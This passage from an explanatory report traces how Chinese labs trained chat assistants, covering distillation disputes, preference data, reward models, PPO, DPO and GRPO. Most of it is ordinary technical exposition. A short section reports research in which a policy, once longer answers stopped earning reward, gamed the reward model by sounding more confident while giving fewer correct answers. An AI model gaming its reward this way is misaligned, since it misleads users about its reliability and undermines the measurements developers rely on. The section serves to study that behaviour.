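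LIMA is good evidence that a strong base model needs little further training to become a usable assistant. It is weaker evidence about RLHF, because LIMA and the models it was compared with were built on different base models, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of the training method. The researchers also acknowledged that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt often produced a weak answer. LIMA could hold a conversation without training on any dialogues, but adding 30 to its training data raised its share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%.

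In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues went further and left the model unchanged. They had Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model write answers, then checked which token its base model would have chosen at each point. The base model's first choice matched the chat model's token 78% of the time, and that token was among its top three choices 92% of the time. Most of the differences were in style, such as greetings and warnings. These figures make the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model was always continuing an answer that the chat model had begun. A few different words at the start can determine whether a model answers a question or lists more questions.

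The researchers then put an instruction and three sample answers at the start of every prompt. With GPT-4 as judge on 1,000 test prompts, the base version of Mistral 7B scored higher than the version its developer had fine-tuned. The largest Llama 2 base model matched its chat version, which Meta had trained with both SFT and RLHF. Safety researchers at Anthropic had used the same trick in 2021, when they turned a base model into an assistant with a prompt containing 14 sample conversations.

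*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) later found that this kind of prompting still fell short of fine-tuning on a standard test of conversation, especially with stronger base models. The prompting also makes every request longer, which raises costs for a company with millions of users.

DeepSeek's R1 experiments show what a modest number of examples can do for a much larger model. Guo and colleagues trained one version of the DeepSeek-V3 base model, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning on checkable problems and no SFT. They trained another version with only SFT, using thousands of R1-Zero's solutions that people and another DeepSeek model had made more readable.

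| Test | R1-Zero (no SFT) | SFT on thousands of examples |
|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval (obeying explicit instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (answers a model judge prefers) | 24.7 | 50.1 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 |

Training on the examples made the model a much better assistant but lowered its mathematics score, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small size of the set. They also argue that SFT in general can hold a model back, because answers written by people often leave out the checking and rethinking that help with hard problems.

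### The dispute over American models' answers

Training one model on another's answers is also called distillation, and companies routinely do it with their own models. American labs object when competitors use their models this way, which their terms of service forbid. In January 2025, days after the release of R1, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek.

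In the revised R1 paper, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek reply that the V3 base model learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books. They acknowledge that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so the model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. But they say they did not intentionally include OpenAI's output in the final phase of text prediction. This reply covers only the training before SFT, so it leaves open where the answers for V3's SFT came from. DeepSeek also told the journal *Nature*'s reviewers in 2025 that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

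Larger accusations followed in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese start-ups, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' output.

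In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, Anthropic counted five campaigns and nearly 200 million exchanges, and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba (Begeek, 2026, *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude*). The same month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

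Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made the broadest claim in a September advisory. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (under its Z.AI name) of extracting billions of tokens. They also called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development, which they inferred from the scale and sophistication of the extraction campaigns.

That inference is shaky. A count of exchanges does not show how many a lab kept for training, or how good its model would have been without them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the published figures do not measure how much distillation contributed to China's AI sector as a whole. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but they came out in August and September 2025, long after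 R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the list cannot explain how DeepSeek built the originals.

The accused companies have said little publicly about the accusations. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed covered the February accusations, and Alibaba had not responded when the state-run *Global Times* asked about the June ones. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), the newspaper's article, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called distillation common practice across the industry and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate in itself, so calling it common practice does not answer the charge about fake accounts.

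The 2026 figures are limited evidence of where Chinese assistants came from, because they concern reasoning, programming and the use of software tools in recent models, years after the first ChatGLM and Qwen assistants. The evidence for early copying is better because groups like the one behind MOSS published the data themselves, but it covers research projects more than the large companies' products.

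### What a copied answer carries with it

Alpaca and MOSS learned from answers that OpenAI's labellers had already influenced. Reinforcement learning had made text-davinci-003 more likely to give the kind of answer the labellers preferred, and ordinary SFT on its output passes some of that tendency on to the new model. The new model's developer doesn't need to collect comparisons, train a reward model or run PPO, and may not have read the research behind these methods.

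Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models gained little knowledge, but the more of ChatGPT's answers they trained on, the less toxic their output became. The models had learned ChatGPT's habit of declining some requests. OpenAI had put a good deal of work into that habit, and the imitators reproduced it by training on the answers.

So a good chatbot made by imitation doesn't show that RLHF was unnecessary. Self-Instruct and LIMA are better evidence for that claim, because neither learned from a model trained on human preferences. The prompting experiments with Llama 2 are also useful, because its text-prediction data ends in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. Later base models are harder to use as evidence because, as DeepSeek found, the web now contains many chatbot answers.

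A copied answer shows the student model what to write but not which alternatives the labellers rejected. The student also learns to answer as the teacher does on every subject, including Chinese politics, where an answer acceptable to OpenAI could get a Chinese provider into trouble. Vicuna did much worse than Baichuan's larger model on Baichuan's own test of such topics. A company that wanted its assistant to follow different preferences from OpenAI's had to write its own examples or collect its own comparisons.

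## Second step: preference data and reward models

Zhipu, Alibaba and Baichuan each collected their own comparisons and trained reward models on them. All three followed InstructGPT's outline but made different choices within it.

| | Zhipu (ChatGLM) | Alibaba (Qwen) | Baichuan (Baichuan 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Sorted by the user's intention, then filtered for clarity | Balanced using about 6,600 tags | Three levels of categories, with over 200 at the lowest |
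| Answers | From ChatGLM's SFT model or various chat models | From Qwen models of several sizes | From Baichuan 2 models of several sizes, after SFT and after PPO |
| Judgements | A choice between two answers | A score for each answer, turned into pairs | A preference, with the size of the gap on a five-step scale |
| Number of comparisons | 221,866 | Not published | Not published |
| Starting point of the reward model | The SFT model | A base model of the same size as the policy | Not published |
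| Accuracy on the lab's own tests | 59% (6 billion parameters), 65% (32 billion) | 74.8% and 69.7% on two sets | 54.5% to 81.5%, depending on the gap |

### Choosing the prompts

A reward model learns only about the kinds of request in its training data, so the labs tried to cover everything users might ask. Yang and colleagues at Baichuan sorted prompts into 6 broad categories, 30 narrower ones and more than 200 narrower still. They wanted enough variety within each category for the reward model to handle unfamiliar requests. Bai and colleagues at Alibaba used their tags to pick prompts that were balanced in variety and complexity.

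Zhipu also removed prompts unlikely to produce useful comparisons. Hou and colleagues used a classifier to check whether each prompt had a clear intention, made sense and was within a model's abilities. A request for a three-day trip to Beijing for under 5,000 passed. "Christmas, Reindeer, Christmas Tree" failed because it is not an intelligible request, and a question about tomorrow's winning lottery number failed because no model can answer it.

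This filter probably makes the reward model worse at judging replies to vague or impossible requests. Real users send such requests, and the best reply is a question or an admission of ignorance. A reward model trained only on clear, answerable prompts has few examples of such replies to learn from.

### Whose answers people compared

Annotators find it hard to choose between two nearly identical answers, and the reward model learns little from their choice. Alibaba therefore generated answers with Qwen models of different sizes and varied the settings that control randomness. Baichuan used its own models at different sizes and stages of training. Hou and colleagues write in their introduction that Zhipu's annotators compared two answers from the SFT model, but in a later section they mention various chat models.

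Yang and colleagues found that answers from other companies' models did not improve their reward model, and they took this as a sign that Baichuan 2 models resemble one another. A further explanation is that the reward model only has to score answers from Baichuan's own policy, so training it on answers that this policy would never produce helps little.

Baichuan later relaxed its rule. *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes adding four open datasets, including Anthropic's comparisons, because most of the company's own judgements concerned Chinese text and the company wanted its models to do better in other languages. By then Baichuan was also more selective about what its annotators saw. Its three strongest models wrote five answers to each prompt, and software removed answers that were too similar. A language model then graded the rest, and the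 team dropped prompts where every answer scored well or the scores were very close.

### What the annotators decided

Zhipu's annotators read a prompt and two answers, which averaged about 268 tokens each, and chose the better one overall. A helpful answer had to meet every requirement in the prompt, give accurate and useful information, and be logically consistent. Grammatical mistakes and unexpected switches between Chinese and English counted against it. Annotators also considered safety, but combined it with helpfulness in a single verdict, a practice that the Safe RLHF researchers at Peking University tried to avoid.

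Hou and colleagues then removed ties and cycles. In a cycle, annotators prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no set of scores can agree with all three judgements.

Alibaba's annotators scored each answer according to a guideline, and the team used the scores to form pairs. The 2017 researchers had found that people compare more consistently than they score, but scoring produces pairs quickly, since five scored answers can form as many as ten pairs. Baichuan also recorded how much better the preferred answer was, from "unsure" to "significantly better".

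A later Chinese project, *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), employed 29 graduates full-time to judge answers in Chinese. Each person made about 40 comparisons a day, with three answers in each. Each comparison yields at most three pairs, so at that pace one person would need about 1,850 working days to produce a set as large as Zhipu's. But Zhipu's annotators may have worked much faster, because *CHEEMS* had unusually thorough checks, with two people judging each prompt independently and further teams reviewing samples.

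### Turning judgements into scores

To make a reward model, developers take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that gives a single number for the whole answer. They then train it with the comparison loss from the 2017 paper. Zhipu started from its SFT model. Alibaba started from a base model, which it first put through preference-model pretraining and then trained on judgements of Qwen's answers.

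Starting from a base model rather than an assistant may not matter much. Wen and colleagues tried both with the Qwen2.5 models and found no significant difference. Alibaba's extra stage seems to help, especially when a lab has few judgements of its own. In *WorldPM*, a project by Alibaba and Fudan University, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained models on these pairs and then fine-tuned them on ordinary preference datasets. The results below are for a 72-billion-parameter model.

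| Preference dataset | Test | Accuracy without the forum stage | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 comparisons | Recognising correct code | 60.8% | 69.3% |
| 7,000 comparisons | Predicting chatbot users' choices | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| 800,000 comparisons | Recognising correct code | 72.2% | 73.5% |
| 800,000 comparisons | Predicting chatbot users' choices | 68.1% | 68.9% |

The comparison loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so scores of 101 and 100 fit a judgement exactly as well as 1 and 0. Hou and colleagues found that the scores fluctuated a great deal during training, and they added a second term to the loss:

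extra loss = r(x, y₁)² + r(x, y₂)²

Here r is the reward model's score, x is the prompt, y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ is the other one. If y₁ scores 1 point higher than y₂, the comparison loss is about 0.31, whatever the two scores are. The extra loss is 0.5 when the scores are 0.5 and −0.5, but 61 when they are 6 and 5, so training pulls the scores towards zero.

The extra term also discourages very large gaps between the two scores, which would mean extreme confidence about a pair. Moving the scores from 1 and −1 to 5 and −5 lowers the comparison loss by only about 0.13 but raises the extra loss from 2 to 50.

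Baichuan's later reward model uses human scores for a similar purpose. Lin and colleagues observed that the comparison loss can overfit before a model has seen all its data once. The loss also trains the model to put answers in order, but not to judge how far apart their scores should be. A reward model might score a perfect answer slightly above a bad one, and that bad answer far above another bad one. The policy could then gain more reward by moving from the lower-scored bad answer to the other than by moving from there to the perfect one.

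Baichuan's annotators therefore rated each answer for helpfulness, fluency and safety as well as ranking it. Baichuan added a term to the loss that penalises the squared difference between the reward model's score and the annotators' rating. Zhipu's extra term uses the same formula but replaces the rating with zero for every answer.

### Length bias

People often prefer longer, well-structured answers, sometimes because the extra length can add useful information. But length is much easier to detect than accuracy, so a reward model may give length too much weight. Wang and colleagues observed this while training on forum answers. Early on, their model agreed with the votes in 82% of pairs where the preferred answer was longer but only 57% where it was shorter. More training raised the second figure without lowering the first, and larger models relied less on length.

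Zhipu had far fewer comparisons and dealt with length bias by changing the data. Hou and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in length. Within each group, they balanced the number of pairs where people preferred the longer answer with the number where people preferred the shorter one.

Take an invented set of 20 pairs:

| Difference in length | People preferred the longer answer | People preferred the shorter answer | Pairs left after balancing |
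|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 tokens | 7 | 3 | 3 of each |
| 200 tokens or more | 3 | 7 | 3 of each |

A reward model could get 14 of the 20 pairs right from length alone, by choosing the longer answer when the difference is small and the shorter one when it is large, even though the longer answer won exactly half the pairs overall. If the lab discards four pairs that fit this rule from each bucket, the rule gets only 6 of the remaining 12 right, which is no better than guessing. Narrower buckets remove more of the bias but hold fewer pairs each, so a small dataset may shrink a great deal.

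The pattern in this example is plausible. Wen and colleagues found that annotators tended to favour the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large. Their correction was simpler than Zhipu's. They split all the pairs into two groups, by whether the longer or the shorter answer had won, and cut the larger group to the size of the smaller. This method would leave the 20 invented pairs unchanged.

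Balancing helps modestly. When Wen and colleagues applied their version to comparisons made by OpenAI's GPT-4o, the resulting reward model's accuracy rose from 77.8% to 79.0% on prompts from public datasets and from 74.3% to 76.8% on requests from real users.

Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they could not remove bias entirely. After PPO training, their 32-billion-parameter model's average answer grew from 306 to 380 tokens, while the 6-billion-parameter model's shrank from 255 to 237. Some of the larger model's additional text may have been useful, so the growth does not prove length bias.

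Replacing the annotators with a model does not solve the problem. *T-pro 2.0* (2025), a report on a Russian language model, found that Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, used as a judge, consistently preferred longer answers regardless of their quality.

### What an accuracy figure means

A reward model's accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Guessing would get 50% right, and no model can be expected to reach 100% because people disagree about which answer is better. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) found that graders' preferences differed for about 20–30% of the data, usually on prompts that were subjective, difficult or obscure.

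Yang and colleagues broke down their reward model's accuracy by how much better people thought the preferred answer was:

| Judgement of the preferred answer | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unsure | 54.5% |
| Negligibly better | 61.1% |
| Slightly better | 70.2% |
| Better | 77.8% |
| Significantly better | 81.5% |

The model did little better than chance when people were unsure themselves, which is hardly a fault. But it also chose wrongly almost one time in five when the difference was supposed to be significant, which is more worrying.

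The breakdown also shows how much the overall score depends on the mix of pairs in the test. This reward model would score 68% on a test with equal numbers of "unsure" and "significantly better" pairs, and 81.5% on one with only "significantly better" pairs. So the scores of 74.8% for Alibaba's reward model and 65% for Zhipu's do not show that Alibaba's was better.

Zhipu's larger reward model was right on only 68% of the comparisons it had trained on, and on 65% of those in the test. Most of its errors therefore did not come from a failure to generalise. Some of the judgements may have been inconsistent, and others may have depended on qualities that the model could not detect.

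Hou and colleagues thought it noteworthy that a reward model with 65% accuracy could guide reinforcement learning at all. It probably can because the policy learns from thousands of scores, so random errors tend to cancel out and the policy still moves towards better answers on average. A systematic error such as length bias does not cancel out, because it pushes all the answers in the same direction, so even a small bias can do more damage than a lot of noise.

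Alibaba's results show how closely accuracy is tied to the data a reward model learns from:

| Test comparisons | After the first stage | After training on Alibaba's own data |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, answers from Qwen before RLHF | 62.7% | 74.8% |
| Alibaba, including answers from Qwen after RLHF | 61.6% | 69.7% |
| Anthropic, "Helpful-base" | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| Anthropic, "Helpful-online" | 65.4% | 64.6% |
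| OpenAI, summaries | 69.6% | 70.0% |

Results improved much only on Alibaba's own two sets. The reward model had learned what Alibaba's annotators wanted from Qwen's answers, but had not become better at judging answers in general. Alibaba was training Qwen, so its annotators' preferences were more useful for the reward model to learn.

Accuracy was also lower on the sets that included answers from RLHF-trained models. This is a problem because the policy produces more answers like these as training continues.

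### Testing reward models in Chinese

In *CHEEMS*, Wen and colleagues from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Xiaohongshu, a social media company, examined whether reward models that did well in English could also predict Chinese speakers' preferences. They took 1,146 prompts from public datasets and 1,346 requests from real users, collected five answers to each from various models, and had people compare the answers three at a time. When the judgements formed a cycle, an algorithm treated the answers in it as equally good.

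They also built a training set with 37,618 comparisons by people and 332,370 by GPT-4o.

| Reward model | RewardBench (English) | Chinese, public prompts | Chinese, users' requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing open model | 93.8% | 75.4% | 74.8% |
| Trained on the human comparisons | 89.7% | 85.2% | 82.3% |
| Trained on GPT-4o's comparisons | 82.2% | 77.8% | 74.3% |
| Trained on GPT-4o's, after filtering and length balancing | 91.7% | 83.7% | 82.6% |
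| Trained on both sets, with GPT-4o's filtered and balanced | 91.9% | 85.7% | 83.2% |

The human set was about a ninth the size of GPT-4o's, but the reward model trained on it did better on all three tests. Wen and colleagues then used a reward model trained on the human judgements to filter out inconsistent judgements from GPT-4o, which closed most of the gap in Chinese. A lab can have people label a small set and use it to clean up a much larger machine-labelled one. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a similar combination of human-checked and machine-made labels.

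The advantage of the human-labelled set is probably somewhat overstated. People labelled the training set and the Chinese test by the same procedure, so the reward model may partly have learned that project's guidelines, much as Alibaba's learned its annotators' preferences. On the English test, which other researchers made, the reward model trained on the human-labelled set did worse than the best existing one.

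Wen and colleagues also trained reward models on other public datasets, always starting from the same Qwen model. The model trained on Anthropic's English comparisons scored 75.3% on the public prompts and 74.0% on users' requests. The best of four Chinese datasets, Huozi, gave 72.8% and 68.2%, and a Chinese version of Anthropic's data gave 70.4% and 64.6%. Anthropic's English data, released in 2022, therefore predicted Chinese preferences better than any of the public Chinese datasets they tried. The project's own human judgements did eight to ten points better still, which suggests that Chinese labs had good reason to pay for their own data.

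The developers of InternLM2, a Chinese model family, trained reward models on 2.4 million private comparisons in Chinese and English, more than ten times Zhipu's number, according to Skywork-Reward-V2. *COIG-P* (2025) adds another public Chinese preference dataset, along with a reward model and a test labelled by postgraduates. On that test, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 judged answers slightly better than the dedicated reward models did, but in Wen and colleagues' tests GPT-4o was well behind the best reward models.

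### Where reward models fail

In Wen and colleagues' tests, existing reward models did best on reasoning, where answers are more clearly right or wrong, and poorly on tasks that depended on understanding a text. However, Hou and colleagues found that their reward model had trouble with one kind of reasoning, identifying errors in code.

More data solves some of these problems. As Wang and colleagues added forum comparisons, their models became steadily better at rejecting answers with planted errors and well-written answers that missed the point. But the models did not get better at predicting which answers people or GPT-4 would like. Wang and colleagues think this was partly because length and formatting came to have less effect on the models' scores, while still influencing crowd workers and GPT-4. Correcting for style made a large difference on those judges' comparisons but very little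 on those of trained experts. A reward model can therefore lose accuracy on a test of such judges' preferences by giving less weight to style.

Correcting a known bias can also create a new one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against an existing reward model, with a penalty for every token. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended factual questions. Without the length penalty, neither its confidence nor its accuracy changed. Once longer answers no longer earned more reward, the model apparently earned it by sounding confident.

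Tests on a fixed set of answers cannot detect this, because it appears only in the answers the policy learns to write. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend training policies against the corrected reward model and checking their answers for changes in several qualities, including length, confidence and flattery. They reviewed 30 published methods for correcting such biases and found that none had enough evidence to show that it had eliminated a bias rather than shifted it elsewhere.

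*GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu's report on a later model, warns that training only on model-written answers tends to produce wordy, formulaic text. Zhipu now adds answers by human experts as examples of good style, and it combines fixed rules, reward models, and models that write out their judgements.

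## Third step: training the policy with PPO, DPO and GRPO

A reward model scores answers, and a separate algorithm uses the scores to update the policy. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with PPO, and Zhipu, Alibaba and Baichuan later did the same with their own models. DPO, from Stanford University, trains the policy on comparisons without reinforcement learning. DeepSeek developed GRPO, a simpler variant of PPO, for mathematics, and developers in other countries have since adopted it.

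### One round of PPO

PPO came from general reinforcement learning research rather than safety research. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) sought a general method that was simple, reliable and data-efficient, and they tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Alec Radford, a co-author, also worked with Christiano on the failed text prototype that year.

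For a language model, every token counts as an action. One round of training has four steps:

1. The policy writes an answer to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores each complete answer, and the software subtracts the KL penalty.
3. A value model estimates, at each point in the answer, how much reward the policy could expect from there. The difference between the outcome and this baseline is called the advantage.
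4. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, within a limit.

The baseline is useful because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. If every answer scores between 5 and 7, training on the raw scores raises the probability of every answer the policy writes, including bad ones. Better answers get a larger increase, so they become more likely than worse ones in the long run, but progress is erratic. Zheng and colleagues explain that subtracting a baseline reduces this noise without changing the average direction of training.

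A value model can also help identify which part of an answer lowered the reward. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the value model predicts a reward of 0.6. The policy writes "Sydney", the predicted reward falls to 0.1, and the final reward is 0. One way to calculate each token's advantage is to subtract the reward predicted just before the token from the final reward. This gives −0.6 for "Sydney" and −0.1 for the next token. Another way is to use the change in predicted reward that the token caused, which is −0.5 for "Sydney". The second method is less noisy in a long answer because it ignores what happens later, but it relies on accurate predictions. PPO usually blends the two.

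The limit in the fourth step works through this formula, which training tries to increase for each token:

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A]

- A is the advantage.
- ρ is the token's probability under the updated policy, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer.
- "clip" replaces ρ with the nearest value between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

Schulman and colleagues suggested an ε of 0.2, and Baichuan used 0.1. Suppose a token had a probability of 10% when the policy wrote it. With an ε of 0.2, the formula gives no extra credit for raising a good token above 12% or lowering a bad one below 8%. It does not limit the penalty for changes in the wrong direction. If an update has made a bad token 1.5 times as likely, the formula uses 1.5 rather than 1.2, so training still pushes the token's probability back down.

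PPO needs this limit because it uses each batch of answers for several updates, and after the first update the answers no longer come from the current policy. Schulman and colleagues compared versions with and without the limit on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The clipped version averaged 0.82, while the version without a limit averaged −0.39.

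Clipping only restrains how much the policy changes in each round, and many small steps can still take it far from the SFT model. The KL penalty discourages this drift, so RLHF normally uses both.

### The cost of four models

PPO keeps the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model in memory at the same time. At two bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 gigabytes, most of the memory of an 80-gigabyte chip. The policy and the value model need several times more because they are being trained, which requires storing extra numbers for every parameter. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) mentions that these two models sometimes share parameters to save memory.

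Zhipu's PPO runs at 32 billion parameters took two to three days on 8 to 16 servers with eight A100 chips each. That is about 3,000 to 9,000 chip-hours, which is not much for a company that trains its own base models. The software was a bigger obstacle. Hou and colleagues found that writing the answers took more than 80% of the training time. For SFT, Zhipu had placed different layers of the model on different chips, each passing its results to the next. This is inefficient when a model writes one token at a time, because most of the chips sit idle. The team therefore had to divide the model differently for PPO, so a lab that could run SFT on a large model could not necessarily run PPO on it.

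### Chinese settings and repairs

| | Zhipu (ChatGLM) | Alibaba (Qwen) | Baichuan (Baichuan 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of training | 600–800 iterations | Not published | 350 iterations |
| Weight of the KL penalty | Not published | 0.04 | 0.2, falling to 0.005 |
| Learning rate of the policy | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Learning rate of the value model | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
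| Adjustment to the scores | Subtracts a reference answer's score | Normalises by a running average | None reported |
| Protection against forgetting | Further training on SFT examples | Further training on ordinary text | None reported |

Baichuan cut the weight of its KL penalty by a factor of 40 during training. At the starting weight, an extra point of reward offsets the penalty for making each token in a 100-token answer about 5% more likely than under the SFT model. At the final weight, it offsets the penalty for making each token more than seven times as likely. Baichuan does not explain the schedule. A strong penalty at the start may have kept the policy from moving far while the value model was still unreliable, but weakening it later makes it easier for the policy to exploit the reward model's errors.

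Alibaba's researchers found that the KL penalty alone was enough to protect common-sense knowledge and reading comprehension from the alignment tax, but not mathematics or code. This conflicts with OpenAI's experience on reading tests. The researchers warn that their result applies to one particular reward model, and they published no figures. The text-prediction term that Alibaba took from OpenAI was also hard to balance. It needed far more text than PPO used, and giving it too much weight stopped the policy from learning what the reward model scored highly.

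Ordinary web text would hardly have reminded Zhipu's model that it was called ChatGLM, so Hou and colleagues used human-written examples of specific tasks instead. Their other main repair was the reference answer, which stops the policy from earning a high reward just because a prompt is of a kind that usually scores well. The model wrote one such answer to each prompt before training, and the reward then became

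r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) − β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here y is the policy's new answer to prompt x, y_ref is the reference answer, and π₀ is the SFT model. The last term is the usual KL penalty. The policy now gets a positive reward only for improving on the reference answer. At the start of training, both answers come from nearly the same model, so the average reward is close to zero. Zhipu found that this made training steadier.

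Before training, Zhipu also had the model write several answers to every prompt and dropped the prompts whose answers all scored about the same, because the policy has nothing to learn from comparing equally good answers. The work on GRPO again uses both this filtering and Zhipu's other idea of judging an answer against another answer to the same prompt.

### DPO: training on comparisons directly

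Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out to avoid most of this machinery. They considered RLHF complex and often unstable, and they showed that a developer could pursue the same goal with a much simpler loss. That goal is the familiar one of earning reward without moving too far from a reference model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π, π_ref)

Here π is the policy, and π_ref is the reference model, usually the SFT model. This problem has a known exact solution:

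π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp[r(x, y)/β] / Z(x)

The best policy, π*, multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by Z(x) makes the results add up to 1. Suppose only two answers, A and B, are possible. The reference model gives A 60% and B 40%, B's reward is 1 point higher, and β is 1. B's factor is then e, or about 2.72, times A's, so the relative weights are 0.6 for A and 1.09 for B. After rescaling, the best policy gives A about 36% and B about 64%.

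Nobody can calculate Z(x) for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation also works backwards, giving the reward from the policy's probabilities:

r(x, y) = β ln[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

In the example, the first term is about 0.48 for B and −0.52 for A, and the difference is B's 1-point lead. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. The preference formula from the 2017 work uses only the difference between two rewards, which means that Z(x) is never needed. Putting the policy's probabilities into that formula gives the DPO loss:

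loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β ln[π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)])

People preferred y₁ to y₂, and σ(z) means 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). This is the loss developers use to fit a reward model, with the policy's own probabilities in place of the scores. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one. It changes the policy more for pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could ruin the model's language.

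DPO needs only two models, the policy and the frozen reference, and the policy generates no answers during training. A lab that can run SFT can therefore also run DPO. DPO uses the same preference comparisons as RLHF, and its objective has the same optimum. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or beat PPO at summarising and at answering single questions.

Despite the mathematical equivalence, DPO can produce different results because it learns from a fixed set of answers. As the policy changes, it may write answers unlike any that people compared, and nothing in the training corrects this. The 2017 researchers saw this problem in Pong when they collected all their comparisons at the start.

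### How Chinese labs changed DPO

Within about four months of the Stanford paper, Baichuan was using DPO to fix safety problems. DeepSeek also used DPO to train a version of its 67-billion-parameter chat model.

Zhipu tried DPO as an alternative to PPO but still trained a reward model, which partly defeats DPO's original purpose of avoiding one. Hou and colleagues used the reward model to choose pairs of answers with clearly different scores, so they could create new pairs without asking annotators to compare each one.

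On AlignBench, a test of Chinese conversation where GPT-4 marks answers out of 10, Zhipu's PPO models outscored its DPO models by 0.07 points at 32 billion parameters and 0.10 at 6 billion. The real difference may be larger, because GPT-4 tends to give longer answers higher marks and the DPO models wrote longer answers. DPO answers averaged 411 tokens against PPO's 380 for the larger model, and 428 against 237 for the smaller one. Hou and colleagues found PPO's small lead unsurprising, given how much more computing it used.

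Alibaba moved from PPO to DPO with Qwen2 in 2024. It first trained the policy on a fixed set of comparisons. In a second stage, the current policy wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and the policy trained on that pair with the DPO loss. The second stage addresses the problem of stale answers, but it brings back the reward model and the sampling that DPO was designed to avoid. Alibaba still did not need a value model, which PPO has to train from scratch, or at least adapt, for each new reward model.

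### GRPO: scoring a group of answers

DeepSeek removed the value model in another way. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, pointed out that it is usually about as large as the policy and that it has a difficult job, because the reward model scores only the finished answer while the value model has to make a prediction at every token. Their alternative, GRPO, estimates the baseline by having the policy answer the same question many times:

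1. The policy writes a group of answers to one question. DeepSeekMath used 64.
2. The reward model scores them all.
3. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.
4. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, and the policy updates with PPO's clipped formula.

In symbols, the advantage of answer i is

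Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose the policy answers a question four times and the answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes the first and last answers more likely and the middle two less likely.

If all four answers score 1, or all four score 0, each score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The policy then learns nothing from the question, although the KL penalty can still pull it towards the reference model.

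Only the differences between scores within a group matter, relative to their spread. This removes the problem Zhipu had with scores that varied between tasks, but it also discards the scores' absolute level and scale. Scores of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1. When a reward model gives four poor answers nearly equal scores, GRPO can still reward two of them as strongly as if they were correct and the others wrong. This is riskier with a learned reward model, whose small score differences may be noise, than with a pass-or-fail test.

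### What DeepSeek kept and what it added

| | PPO for language models | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to each prompt in a round | Usually one or a few | A large group |
| Baseline | Value model's prediction | Group's average score |
| Advantage | Can differ from token to token | The same for the whole answer |
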